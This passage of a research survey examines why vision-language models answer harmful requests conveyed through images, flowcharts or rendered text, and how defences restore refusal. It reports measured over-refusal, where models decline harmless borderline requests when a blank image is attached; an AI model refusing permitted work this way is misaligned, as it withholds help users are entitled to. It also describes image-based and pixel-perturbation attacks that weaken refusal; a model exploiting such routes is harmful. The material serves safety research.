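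But Zou and colleagues' explanation predicts the same results. If some images hide harm better than others, the model will recognise harm less often in the requests it answers than in those it refuses, and $d$ will include that difference. Removing $d$ would then restore refusal by restoring recognition. To distinguish the explanations, researchers could move a harmful request along $d$ and ask the model whether the request is harmful. If the model still answered "yes" but became more likely to comply, the direction would affect refusal without affecting recognition.

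The warnings are more direct evidence that the model recognises the harm, but Wei and colleagues counted them by keyword. Their list includes "illegal" and "unethical", but also phrases common in ordinary advice, such as "please note that" and "it is essential to". In their example answer, "it is essential to" introduces advice on avoiding detection. That answer also ends with a real warning that the activity is illegal, so the method does find some genuine cases. Measuring how often these phrases appear in answers to harmless requests would show how many of the matches are false.

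Even a genuine warning at the end of an answer may not show that the model recognised the harm before answering, because it could have recognised it only while writing. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured harm and refusal signals in text-only models at the end of the request and during the first 32 tokens of the answer. For some requests that the models failed to refuse, the harm signal was strong and the refusal signal weak from the start. For others, the harm signal was weak at first but became strong once the model was writing the harmful answer.

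Chua and colleagues' results also suggest that each explanation can be right for different requests to the same model. When a request disguised its harmful content as program code, both signals were weak at the end of the request. Code is typed text, but like a flowchart, it expresses an instruction in a form unlike most safety training examples.

The age of the models also limits Wei and colleagues' conclusions. Their main analysis of the three groups of hidden states covers only the older models. They also tested JRS-Rem on newer Qwen models, where it reduced harmful answers, but there were fewer to begin with. Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to 2.4% of the HADES requests before the defence and 0.9% after it, compared with 84.9% and 12.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

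Adding an image to a harmful typed request makes at least one newer model more likely to refuse. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of these requests without an image and between 88% and 99% with one, even if the image was blank.

### Signals before the first word of the answer

Hidden states at the end of the input avoid the problem of late recognition, since the model hasn't written anything yet. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, used them to predict whether a request is harmful. They collected words that models tend to use when refusing and converted the last token's hidden state at each layer into scores over the vocabulary. They then measured how closely the scores matched the list:

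$$F_\ell=\cos(W_U h_\ell,\,r)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix the model normally uses to choose words, and $r$ has a 1 for each word on the list and a 0 for every other word. The team added up $F_\ell$ over the layers that best separated six safe examples from six unsafe ones.

The results below give the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the probability was 0.976 for harmful instructions given as typed text and 0.846 for similar instructions rendered as images. CogVLM and Qwen-VL showed similar drops. The models therefore had some information about whether a request was harmful before they answered, but it was less clear when the text was rendered as an image.

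On MM-SafetyBench, the score for LLaVA-1.6-7B was 0.997, which seems to contradict Zou and colleagues' weak probe results on the same benchmark. However, the harmless requests came from a general test of visual ability, so their images and questions differed from those in the harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues' typed comparison is fairer, because half of its harmless requests had the same step-by-step form as the harmful ones.

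The signal also peaked in later layers, and was weaker, for harmful requests that used images indirectly than for direct requests. Later peaks were associated with more harmful answers. This resembles the finding that rendered and typed words converge late on harmless tasks.

Jiang and colleagues' score can't show whether recognition or refusal is late, because their final word list includes both words that suggest refusal, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and words that suggest recognition, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful". Scoring the two groups separately would be a simple first test of the competing explanations.

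### Evidence from newer models

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied how Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B handle harm conveyed by images. In a pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the typed words expressed the harm, compared with 53.3% when the image did.

The team read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe responses. Half were responses to harmless text with a harmful image, and the other half were to text and images that were harmless separately but harmful together. In 37% of the responses, the model seemed to ignore the risky part of the image. In the other 63%, it responded to that part without raising any safety concern. For example, it identified an object in a photograph as a firearm and then gave general advice on changing its parts.

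The larger group doesn't necessarily support Wei and colleagues, because a model can see a firearm without recognising that a request about it is harmful. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model missed the safety implication. But they count a warning as a safe response, so their sample couldn't include many cases of the kind Wei and colleagues describe. The hidden states may also have carried a harm signal even when the response didn't mention harm.

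The team paired each unsafe image with two questions that had the same intent, one openly harmful and one harmlessly worded. The models' hidden states for the two questions were similar in general meaning but clearly different along the refusal direction. In the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention given to text, and visual tokens with harmful meanings received 3.0% of the attention given to the image. The two shares aren't directly comparable, since attention to an image may be spread over many more tokens.

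Xiao and colleagues also found a direction that raised refusal of these harmful requests much more than refusal of harmless ones. In Qwen3-VL-8B it came from layer 16, before the layers most involved in refusal (19 to 30), which suggests that the problem lies partly before refusal. The refusal mechanism still works with images, since *MMAligner* (2026) reports that strengthening the safety signals found in text made four models refuse even harmless requests with images.

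*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh et al., 2026) found a similar weakness with captioned pictures. Each picture and caption was harmless alone, and the harm came only from the combination. Models usually understood both parts but failed to combine them into the harmful meaning. Their judgements also changed little when the researchers made a change that should have reversed the correct answer. This supports the view that models miss the harm, although the task was to detect harmful content rather than refuse a request.

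The best recent evidence that models recognise harm and still answer comes from asking for the same answer in two forms. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave five models 15,401 harmful questions about images. They asked each question twice, once for an answer in words and once for the location of a person, object or area in the image. On questions that invited a social stereotype, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 88.8% of the time when asked to answer in words but only 15.0% when asked for a location. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a smaller gap on directly harmful requests, refusing 93.6% of the time in the first case and 74.1% in the second.

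The image and the question were the same each time, so it is hard to attribute these gaps to the image hiding the harm. One of the models, VisionReasoner-7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the stereotype questions, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, yet the model gave a location more than 99% of the time. On at least 63% of these questions, then, it answered after reasoning that supported refusal, so recognising the harm too late can't explain those answers.

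However, the typed text of Shayegani and colleagues' questions often made the harm clear, and the models failed because they were asked for a different kind of output. These results show that newer models can recognise harm and still answer, but not that an image causes them to do so.

### When the harm depends on an arrow

A dangerous fuse diagram most resembles a request whose words and image are harmless separately but harmful together. The diagram's labels and arrows are harmless individually, and a model has to combine them to see that someone would open a live panel. Results from Xiao and colleagues and from Saha and colleagues suggest that models often fail at this kind of combination even when they have identified the parts.

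Models like Qwen3-VL-8B, at least, are therefore more likely to have missed the harm in such a diagram than to have recognised it and still answered. But when a diagram's labels name a harmful activity, a model that can read them has much the same evidence of harm as it would from typed words. If it still answers, it is more plausible that it recognised the harm and didn't refuse.

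## Do repairs that restore refusal show where it was lost?

A defence that makes a model refuse harmful images again can also help explain why it had stopped refusing. If reversing one change inside the model restores refusal, that change may have been the cause. Zou et al. and Wei et al. both applied this reasoning to their own defences but reached different explanations. Yin, Bodin and colleagues compared several such defences under the same conditions, at three layers in each of five models, in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

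### Subtracting the average image shift

The team started with requests that a model refused without an image. They added a harmless image to each request and measured the image shift $\Delta(x)$, the resulting change in the hidden state. Averaging the directions of these shifts gave a single direction $u$ of length 1. For new requests with harmful images, they then changed the hidden state $h$ at one layer:

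$$h'=h-\alpha\,\lVert\Delta(x)\rVert\,u$$

With $\alpha=1$, this subtracts a vector as long as the shift that a harmless image causes for the same request. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised refusal from 15.9% to 61.9% of 63 requests. Subtracting an equally long vector in a random direction left refusal at 15.9%, so the increase depended on the specific direction rather than on disturbing the model. The direction came from harmless images alone, which suggests that adding any image causes part of the failure.

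The size of the effect is much less certain. The same model and layer reached only 34.9% in the team's comparison of defences and 32.5% in a test of different values of $\alpha$. Yin and colleagues attribute the first discrepancy to the comparison's mix of new requests and those used to compute the direction, but such overlap would normally make a defence look better.

The size of the gain depends even more on how refusal is measured. Across the 15 combinations of model and layer, the average gain was 41 points when the team counted stock refusal phrases, but 8 points when Llama-3.1-8B judged the responses. The judge also counted deflections and soft refusals, so the refusal rate before any defence was already 81–95% by its labels, compared with 11–32% by phrase counting. Much of the 41-point gain may therefore be a change from soft refusals to stock ones. The judge could also be too lenient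 about what counts as a refusal, since the two measures agreed on only 43% of labels. By either measure, the image shift increased refusal more than the random direction did in 13 of the 15 combinations.

Some of the requests, such as those from MM-SafetyBench, refer to an image that contains the harmful content. When a model declines one of these requests without its image, it may be doing so only because the image is missing, and subtracting the image shift could restore that response.

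The test of $\alpha$ casts doubt on whether the method works by undoing the shift. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shifts caused by harmful images had an average cosine of 0.62 with $u$. If they were as long as the shifts caused by harmless images, $\alpha\approx0.62$ would return the state to its no-image position along $u$. But refusal rose only from 10.0% with no subtraction to 12.5% at $\alpha=0.5$ and 17.5% at $\alpha=0.75$, and it kept rising to 72.5% at $\alpha=2$.

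Harmful images shift the state further than harmless ones, so the state may return to its no-image position at an $\alpha$ above 0.62. But $\alpha=2$ would overshoot that position unless harmful images shifted the state more than three times as far as harmless ones. The curve is rough, with only 40 requests, but it suggests that much of the gain comes from pushing the state past its no-image position, towards refusal.

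### Do harmful images shift the state differently?

Harmful and harmless images shift hidden states in similar directions. The cosine similarity between the two average shifts was 0.95 at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and at least 0.75 everywhere else. Yin and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of image differ mainly in how far they shift the hidden states along a shared direction.

Their probes give this only weak support. A state's position along the line distinguished harmful from harmless images with an average score of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that used the whole hidden state scored about 0.99, even after the team removed the line. So nearly all the information that separates the two kinds of image is available elsewhere in the hidden state, though some of it may reflect picture style rather than harm.

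The team also compared the average image shift with a text refusal direction, which points towards answering because they subtract it to restore refusal. The cosine between the two was positive in all 15 combinations, with a mean of 0.35. Images therefore move the state partly towards answering, which agrees with Zou and colleagues' account. But at a cosine of 0.35, only about 12% of the shift's squared length lies along the text direction.

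The table shows refusal rates at the latest layer tested in each model, with refusals identified by stock phrases. The "harmful minus harmless" column gives the rates after subtracting the difference between the two average shifts, a simplified version of Zou and colleagues' defence. The last column gives the rates with a typed instruction to ignore the image.

| Model | No defence (%) | Image shift (%) | Harmful minus harmless (%) | Text direction (%) | Random (%) | Instruction (%) |
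|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5 | 52.3 | 70.8 | 33.8 | 15.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.5 | 36.9 | 76.9 | 47.7 | 24.6 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3 | 64.6 | 50.8 | 44.6 | 27.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 89.6 | 52.1 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 21.3 | 74.5 | 53.2 | 68.1 | 23.4 | 17.0 |

In three of the models, subtracting the difference between harmful and harmless images restored the most refusal. That would be surprising if the two differed only in distance along one line. In Qwen2.5-VL, the typed instruction restored more refusal than any change to the hidden states. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same instruction moved the hidden state further from its no-image position, so when an instruction restores refusal, it probably doesn't do so by undoing the image shift.

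Yin and colleagues also found that the image-shift directions of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral were nearly at right angles, and that neither direction worked in the other model. They conclude that the direction depends on the architecture. However, models trained separately can encode the same information along unrelated directions, so the result doesn't show that images affect the two models differently.

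The subtraction had little effect on ordinary visual questions. With the subtraction at layer 16, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 68.4% on an English benchmark, compared with 68.9% normally and 33.2% without images, so it could still use the picture. The paper reports identical accuracies for the text direction in all 15 combinations on two versions of this benchmark, which may be a mistake. The team didn't test whether the subtraction makes models refuse harmless requests. All five models are also fairly old, and *The Uncontrolled Variable* reports that a blank image makes several newer ones refuse harmless requests more often.

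### Describing the image first

Another approach is to describe the image in words so that the model's training on typed text can apply. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) introduced a defence of this kind. Zou and colleagues' ShiftDC keeps the image but uses a description of it to decide how far to move the hidden state.

In *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested ShiftDC on a LLaVA model built on Llama 2. Some images combined a generated scene, rendered words and pixel changes designed to weaken refusal. ShiftDC reduced the rate of harmful answers to these images from 56.9% to 16.8%. Without the rendered words, the rate fell only from 44.9% to 32.9%. The image description that ShiftDC relies on can repeat words that appear in a picture, but it can't convey pixel changes that the describer doesn't notice.

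Zou and colleagues found that ShiftDC made models only slightly more likely to call harmless requests harmful. But in tests by Jiang, Liang and colleagues, it raised the average time per harmless request from 3.7 to 10.7 seconds and lowered the score on visual maths questions from 29.2 to 23.4.

Models can also refuse to describe an image. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) asks models to describe images that contain hazardous instructions and counts a refusal as over-refusal. A system that needs a description before it can answer would fail whenever the model refused to give one.

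When a model's own description of an image names the harm and restores refusal, the model must have extracted the harmful content from the image, so a failure to read the image did not cause the missing refusal. The model may have failed to recognise the harm from visual tokens, or it may have recognised the harm and still not refused. This repair can't show which happened, because the description puts the content into text, which can trigger both recognition and refusal.

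### Giving less weight to visual tokens

Jiang, Liang and colleagues' own defence, DTR, needs no description. It multiplies each visual token by a weight between 0 and 1 and searches for the weights that minimise

$$\frac{h(w)\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert}+\lambda\,\lVert h(1)-h(w)\rVert$$

Here $h(w)$ is the last token's hidden state with weights $w$, $h(1)$ is the original state, and $d$ points from harmful to harmless typed requests. The first term favours weights that move the state towards refusal, and the second limits how much the state changes. After four steps of this search, DTR drops the visual tokens with the lowest weights.

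On the same combined images, DTR reduced the rate of harmful answers from 56.9% to 15.9%. The team reports ability scores instead of an over-refusal rate. The object-recognition score stayed at 50.3, while the text-reading score fell from 33.4 to 30.6. The maths score fell by nearly a fifth, from 29.2 to 23.8, although the team calls these losses negligible.

The team interprets a low weight as a sign that the token had suppressed refusal. But DTR chooses weights that move the state towards refusal, so its success can't confirm that interpretation. A token might instead get a low weight because it makes the request answerable. DTR also cut failures from 66.5% to 7.4% when only the typed words were harmful, which means it restored refusal in those cases by changing tokens from a safe image.

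### Projecting out unsafe components

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, tried to remove the parts of a model's activity that distinguish attacks from ordinary inputs. Their method, CARE, finds directions $v$ along which activity varies much more on attacks than on harmless images:

$$C_{\text{attack}}\,v=\lambda\,C_{\text{harmless}}\,v$$

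The matrices $C$ describe how activity varies in each group, and a large $\lambda$ marks a direction in which activity varies disproportionately during attacks. CARE removes the top 256 directions from the MLP outputs in the middle layers and adds back some typical harmless activity. It uses separate sets of directions for text and images.

On MM-SafetyBench, CARE reduced Qwen2.5-VL's rate of harmful answers from 36.3% to 8.7%, while a random projection left the rate at 36.1%. Removing the visual part of CARE's projection raised the rate to 26.7%, and removing the text part raised it to 17.5%, so both parts contributed.

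Fu and colleagues found that over-refusal rose from 15.1% to 21.9% on OR-Bench-1k, a set of harmless requests that models tend to mistake for harmful ones. It rose from zero to 1.6% and 2.5% on two sets of ordinary visual questions and stayed at zero on a third.

These results show that the removed directions affect harmful answers, but they do not show that the directions represent harm. The attack examples included pictures of rendered text, while the harmless examples were photographs, so some of the 256 directions may represent text in an image. Adding more varied photographs to the harmless set improved the model's scores on all three sets of visual questions, so what CARE removes depends partly on which images are in that set.

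### Training on harmful images

Safety training with images can work with few examples. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) paired each of 700 photographs with two typed requests, one harmless and one harmful only in combination with the picture. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the resulting 1,400 examples. On a separate benchmark of harmful combinations, safe answers rose from 26.3% to 69.5%, while refusal of harmless requests rose from 0.2% to 7.0%.

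Another version of the model, from a much larger reinforcement learning project, gave safe answers 61.1% of the time but refused 42.3% of the harmless requests. Models with similar safety scores can therefore differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests.

Perhaps the model could already recognise most of these dangers, and 1,400 examples were enough to connect recognition to refusal. But the two requests for each photograph were worded differently, so the model could also have learned to refuse certain kinds of wording.

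In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a shortcut of this kind in LLaVA models trained on image safety data. In one popular training set, more than 80% of the harmless questions began with the same word, while other openings appeared mostly or only in harmful questions. The trained models learned to associate those other openings with refusal, and refused harmless questions reworded to begin with them.

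Chen and colleagues instead used unlearning, which reduces the influence of harmful examples without teaching the model to match questions with refusals. This cut unnecessary refusals by up to 84%. Paired requests with identical wording, as in ContraSafe-VL, can also discourage the shortcut.

### Why success doesn't identify the cause

A repair can compensate for a fault without reversing it. Suppose a model refuses whenever a single score is above 3. Typed harmful requests score 5, and typed harmless ones score 1. The same harmful requests score only 2 as images, so the model answers them.

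One possible fault is that the model mostly misses the harm in images, so harmful requests drop to 2 and harmless ones stay at 1. Another is that any image lowers the score by 3, so harmful requests drop to 2 and harmless ones to −2. A repair that adds a fixed amount at the end has these effects:

| Fault | Added | Harmful image | Harmless image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses the harm | 1.5 | 3.5, refuses | 2.5, answers |
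| Every image lowers the score | 1.5 | 3.5, refuses | −0.5, answers |
| Model misses the harm | 3 | 5, refuses | 4, refuses |
| Every image lowers the score | 3 | 5, refuses | 1, answers |

The weaker repair works equally well for both faults, although it reverses neither completely. The stronger repair distinguishes them, but only by its effect on harmless images. Over-refusal is therefore important evidence about the cause as well as a practical problem. A repair that stays selective over a wide range of strengths suggests that the harm signal survived, so the selectivity of MARS is informative. Yin and colleagues tested several strengths, but only on harmful requests.

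The layer where a repair works doesn't show where refusal was lost either. Fu and colleagues tried CARE in the early, middle and late layers of Qwen2.5-VL, and the average rates of harmful answers were 12.1%, 11.5% and 13.8%. The repair worked almost as well in the early and late layers as in the middle ones, though Fu and colleagues take the middle layers' small advantage as confirmation that they had found the right place. Yin and colleagues found that subtracting the image shift worked best in the latest layer they tested in every model. Later layers more directly control the first words of an answer, where stock refusal phrases usually appear, so a repair there could work wherever the fault began.

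A repair may make a model safer than it was before the fault. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) tests a defence that uses directions found in typed requests. Without the defence, adding a blank image raised LLaVA's rate of harmful answers from 15% to 34%. The defence reduced that rate to 6%, but it also reduced the rate without an image from 15% to 4%, so it must have made the model more cautious in general, whether or not it also corrected for the image.

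*When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of compensation. The team had Qwen3-VL-235B solve an unrelated, harmless visual problem with an image-processing tool before showing it a harmful image. The rate of harmful answers fell from 36.1% to 23.8%, although the harmful request and its image were unchanged. When the team replaced the image returned by the tool with noise, the rate was still only 25.7%. A text-only exchange before the harmful request had almost no effect.

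Tian and colleagues achieved a similar reduction in the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, from 36.6% to 23.8%, by adding a safety direction to its hidden states. The tool call had reduced the same model's rate from 34.2% to 22.3%. That doesn't show that the model originally failed because it lacked a tool call, and the success of the added direction is no better evidence that it failed because of a deficit along that direction.

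### What the repairs would do to an arrow

Describing the image is the repair most likely to lose a diagram's arrows. The dangerous version of the fuse diagram might be described as "a flowchart about replacing a fuse", which sounds harmless. Even a detailed transcription can leave out or reverse an arrow, as in Zhang and colleagues' insurance flowchart. If the description is wrong, a model that relies on it may treat the dangerous diagram as safe or the safe one as dangerous. Telling the model to ignore the image would discard both the labels and the arrows.

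Reweighting could also remove an arrow, because a small arrowhead may lie within a single visual token. If DTR dropped that token from the dangerous fuse diagram, the model might describe the usual safe procedure without recognising the danger. On a harmless diagram, losing the arrow could lead to a wrong answer. DTR's lower maths and text-reading scores suggest that it may lose fine visual detail.

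CARE's effect on arrows is harder to predict. It removes 256 directions from a 3,584-dimensional space in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and nothing in the method protects the directions that carry layout. Flowcharts may also be more like its attack images, which contain text, than its harmless photographs. Including ordinary diagrams in the harmless set would reduce both risks.

Like re-centring, subtracting the average image shift removes the same vector from the model's states for two diagrams with the same typed request, so any difference the arrows make between those states remains. It also pushes both states equally far towards refusal. The repair therefore can't make the model refuse only the dangerous version unless reversing the arrow had already changed the state in a way that affects refusal.

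Training removes nothing from the image, and it is the only one of these repairs that could teach a model to connect an arrow's direction with danger. Training on photographs paired with harmful questions is unlikely to teach that. The examples would need to include diagrams with the same words but different arrows, and the model would need to be able to tell which way the arrows point.

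## How can the effect of layout be separated from everything else?

Redrawing a typed request as a flowchart changes several things at once. The model now receives an image, the words are pixels instead of typed tokens, short labels replace full sentences, and arrows show the order of the steps. Any of these changes could affect how often a model refuses, and so could a failure to read the picture.

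The changes can also offset one another, so a flowchart layout can make refusal less likely even when the overall refusal rate rises. Suppose a model refuses 12% of a set of sensitive but harmless requests as typed prose, 40% when a blank image comes with the typed prose, 35% when the same prose is a picture, and 25% when the requests are flowcharts. Attaching an image added 28 percentage points, moving the words into the image removed 5, and replacing the prose with a flowchart removed another 10. Comparing only typed prose with flowcharts would show a 13-point rise and wrongly suggest that the flowchart layout made the model more cautious.

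### Refusals caused by a blank image

These numbers are hypothetical, but an attachment effect of that size is realistic. *The Uncontrolled Variable* tested four commercial models on harmless requests with and without a plain white image. Each request had the same text both times, and the image was always the same file, so it couldn't convey anything about a particular request.

The table shows the percentage of requests that were refused, out of 100 of each kind. The borderline requests, taken from OR-Bench, look harmful but aren't.

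| Model | Neutral, no image | Neutral, blank image | Borderline, no image | Borderline, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 2 | 12 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 14 | 11 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 2 | 16 | 13 |

The borderline requests in this sample covered only deception and harassment because the team had taken the first 100 from a file sorted by topic. They then tested the three affected models on 300 requests from all ten of the benchmark's topics. The blank image raised refusal by 35 to 52 points, so the narrow sample hadn't exaggerated the effect.

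Three open models showed no clear increase in refusals of borderline requests with the blank image. Refusal went from 38% to 37% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 4% to 2% in Pixtral-12B and from 48% to 55% in InternVL3-8B. In InternVL3-8B, 13 requests changed from an answer to a refusal and 6 changed the other way, which is compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 15. A fourth open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, refused 28 to 32 points more often with the blank image in three separate runs.

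On harmful requests, even the direction of the effect differs between models. The blank image cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of harmful answers from 18% to 0% but raised Pixtral-12B's from 48% to 81%. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect of attaching an image in every model they study.

### Length, serving system and wording

An image adds tokens to the input, so a model might refuse more just because the input is longer. One experiment tested this by padding typed requests to Qwen3-VL-8B with neutral filler. The model refused 54% of the borderline requests both without filler and with about 2,310 tokens of it, but refused 86% with a blank image of about the same number of tokens.

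Companies may also add their own filters to the models they host. The team ran Gemma 3 12B, whose weights are public, both on their own server and through a commercial host. Refusal rates differed by at most 3 points between the two, and the blank image raised them by 7 points on both. That increase is too small to show how much a host contributes to the much larger increases in other models. Qwen3-VL-8B is better evidence that filters aren't needed for a large increase, because the team ran it without any and still found one.

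Perhaps the model reacts to being told about an image. To test this, the team wrote a system message for Qwen3-VL-8B that mentioned an image but was true whether or not one was attached. The message alone raised refusal from 51% to 59%, which could be chance. Attaching the blank image while keeping the message raised refusal from 59% to 79%, and no request changed from a refusal to an answer.

The wording of the instruction had a larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no image attached, an instruction to respond to the text of the request raised its refusal rate from 14% to 24%. Adding a statement that any attached file was a meaningless placeholder raised it to 40%. A study of diagrams therefore needs the same typed instruction in every condition, because a change in the instruction could otherwise cause the difference in refusal rates.

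The content of an irrelevant image can also affect refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 47% of borderline requests with a blank image and 67% to 74% with one of three unrelated line drawings of the same size. The same drawings slightly lowered refusal in GPT-4o mini. A flowchart might therefore change a model's behaviour just because it contains lines, regardless of what they mean. Image size can have an effect too, as Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate was 16 percentage points higher with a large blank image than with a small one.

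### Models that look safe because they can't read

A low rate of harmful answers may mean only that the model didn't understand the request. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) call this "safety-by-failure" in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. They translated a benchmark of harmful requests into 12 languages and gave models each request either as typed text or as words in an image.

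PALO, a model that learned most of its languages late in training, gave harmful answers to up to 35% of the requests when the words in the image were English, and to between 0% and 4% when they were Bengali, Hindi or Urdu. But PALO almost never refused in those three languages either. It invented descriptions of the image or produced irrelevant text, and the judge, following the team's instructions, counted even gibberish as safe.

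Malik and colleagues contrast PALO with Qwen3-VL, which was trained on many languages throughout. Qwen3-VL gave harmful answers to typed requests least often in English (3%) and most often in Bengali (16%), the reverse of PALO's pattern. They conclude that Qwen3-VL understands the requests and refuses them.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker for words in images. Qwen3-VL refused between 4% and 21% of those requests, depending on the languages, and gave harmful answers to between 5% and 16%, so at least 63% of its responses were neither. Some of these could have been sensible, cautious replies, but others could have come from misreading the image.

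Diagrams create the same problem, but it is harder to notice. A model that reads every label but ignores the arrows can give a fluent, relevant answer that describes the wrong procedure. Researchers therefore need to count misreadings separately from refusals and correct answers.

*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a test for models that take sound and images, does this with a conditional refusal rate:

$$\text{conditional refusal rate}=\frac{\text{responses that refuse and show understanding}}{\text{responses that show understanding}}$$

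Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 diagrams for reasons that show it understood them, answers 40 correctly and misreads 40. Its overall refusal rate is 20%, but its conditional rate, which counts only the diagrams it understood, is 20 out of 60, or 33%. A short refusal may not show whether the model understood the diagram, so it is safer to test reading in a separate conversation, for example by asking the model to list the diagram's connections. Conditional rates can mislead if a model understands only the easiest diagrams, because those may contain different requests from the ones it understands as text. Comparing only the requests that the model understood in both forms avoids this problem.

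### Six versions of the same request

A controlled comparison would give each request in six forms:

- typed prose;
- a typed edge list, which has one line for each arrow, such as "A → B";
- typed prose with a blank image;
- rendered prose;
- a diagram;
- the same diagram with its arrows reversed.

The requests should be harmless, some neutral and some borderline, so that the study can measure over-refusal without asking for harmful content. Borderline requests are more informative, because a model that answers nearly every neutral request leaves few refusals to compare. However, the results might not extend to harmful requests, as the blank image's varying effects suggest.

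| Comparison | What it isolates | What could still interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Typed prose and typed edge list | Breaking sentences into labels and links | The list may sound less natural or lose hints about intent |
| Typed prose without and with a blank image | Attaching an image | The result may depend on the image's size or colour |
| Typed prose with a blank image, and rendered prose | Moving the words from typed text into the image | The image also gains visible content |
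| Rendered prose and diagram | Replacing sentences with boxes and arrows | The wording changes along with the layout |
| Diagram and reversed diagram | The direction of the arrows | The model may not be able to read them |

The comparison between rendered prose and the diagram is the least controlled, because a diagram usually has fewer words as well as a different layout. Researchers could subtract the difference in refusal rates between typed prose and the typed edge list, but this assumes that shorter wording has the same effect in an image as in typed text. In the hypothetical example, if the model refused 9% of the typed edge lists, the wording would account for 3 of the 10 points and the layout for 7. A picture of the edge list would be a better control, since it could contain the same labels and links as the diagram without the two-dimensional layout.

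The comparison could also include typed prose with an unrelated flowchart attached, to show whether boxes and lines affect refusal when they have nothing to do with the request. It could also include a typed edge list with its arrows reversed, to show whether the model treats the original and reversed orders differently when it doesn't have to read them from an image. If the model treats them the same, we can't learn much about its vision from the reversed diagram.

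Reversing an arrow should make some procedures riskier and others safer, as it can with the fuse diagram. If a model reacts only to how unusual the reversed diagrams are, it might refuse more of them in both groups. If it responds to their meaning, it should refuse more of the riskier procedures and fewer of the safer ones. Models may also respond to a risky sequence of steps with a warning or a correction, so judges should record these separately from refusals.

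Researchers should keep the typed instruction, image size, font and box positions the same across versions wherever possible. They should also run all the versions together in random order, because refusal rates can change from one run to the next. In the blank-image study, Qwen3-VL-8B refused between 51% and 54% of the same typed requests, depending on the run, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable.

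### Studies that already cover part of this

No published study appears to run the whole comparison. Li and colleagues come closest on refusal, comparing typed requests, typed requests with a blank image, and requests rendered as images. But when they moved a request into an image, they also changed the typed question. Half of the models refused more than 90% of the harmful typed questions regardless of the image, so their refusal rates had little room to rise. The team also tested harmless questions, but paired them with unrelated images. The study included no edge lists or diagrams.

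Zhang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of layout, because they compared diagrams with typed versions of the same connections, but they measured only the accuracy of the answers. They reversed arrows only in the typed version. Their control, reversing an irrelevant arrow, is worth repeating in images because it would show whether a model reacts to the arrow's meaning or to any change to the picture.

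Other studies compare text with images of scenes. *MMAligner* tests 972 requests, each as text alone and as text with an image. Adding the image lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 32 percentage points on average across four open models, by 26 in GPT-5.4 mini and by 22 in Gemini 3 Flash. The two commercial models also judged the harmful pairs, and agreed that at least 97% had the same intent in both forms.

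GPT-5.4 mini then judged the answers that the open models gave instead of refusing. Depending on the model, 83% to 98% of these answers addressed at least part of the harmful request, so a complete failure to understand it can't explain most of the drop. This check would be too lenient for diagrams, because an answer can address the right topic but put the steps in the wrong order.

*CSR-Bench* (2026) compares each request that uses an image with a single typed sentence meant to preserve its intent. A language model writes the sentence and can make the intent more explicit than in the original request. A drop in refusals could then come from the wording as well as the image.

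*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash moral dilemmas as text, as captions and as images, and checked how accurately models could transcribe the images. In one set, Gemini refused 0.55% of the texts, 0.91% of the captions and 0.06% of the images. At these rates, a study of a few hundred requests would have almost no refusals to compare.

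### How many requests would be enough?

Each request appears in every form, so researchers can compare a model's responses to two forms of the same request. McNemar's test, the standard method for such pairs, uses only the pairs in which the outcome changes. If $p_1$ is the share that changes from an answer to a refusal and $p_2$ the share that changes the other way, the number of pairs needed is approximately

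$$n=\frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_1+p_2}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the given size, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. If 15% of pairs change one way and 5% the other,

$$n=\frac{(1.96\sqrt{0.20}+0.84\sqrt{0.19})^2}{0.10^2}\approx 155$$

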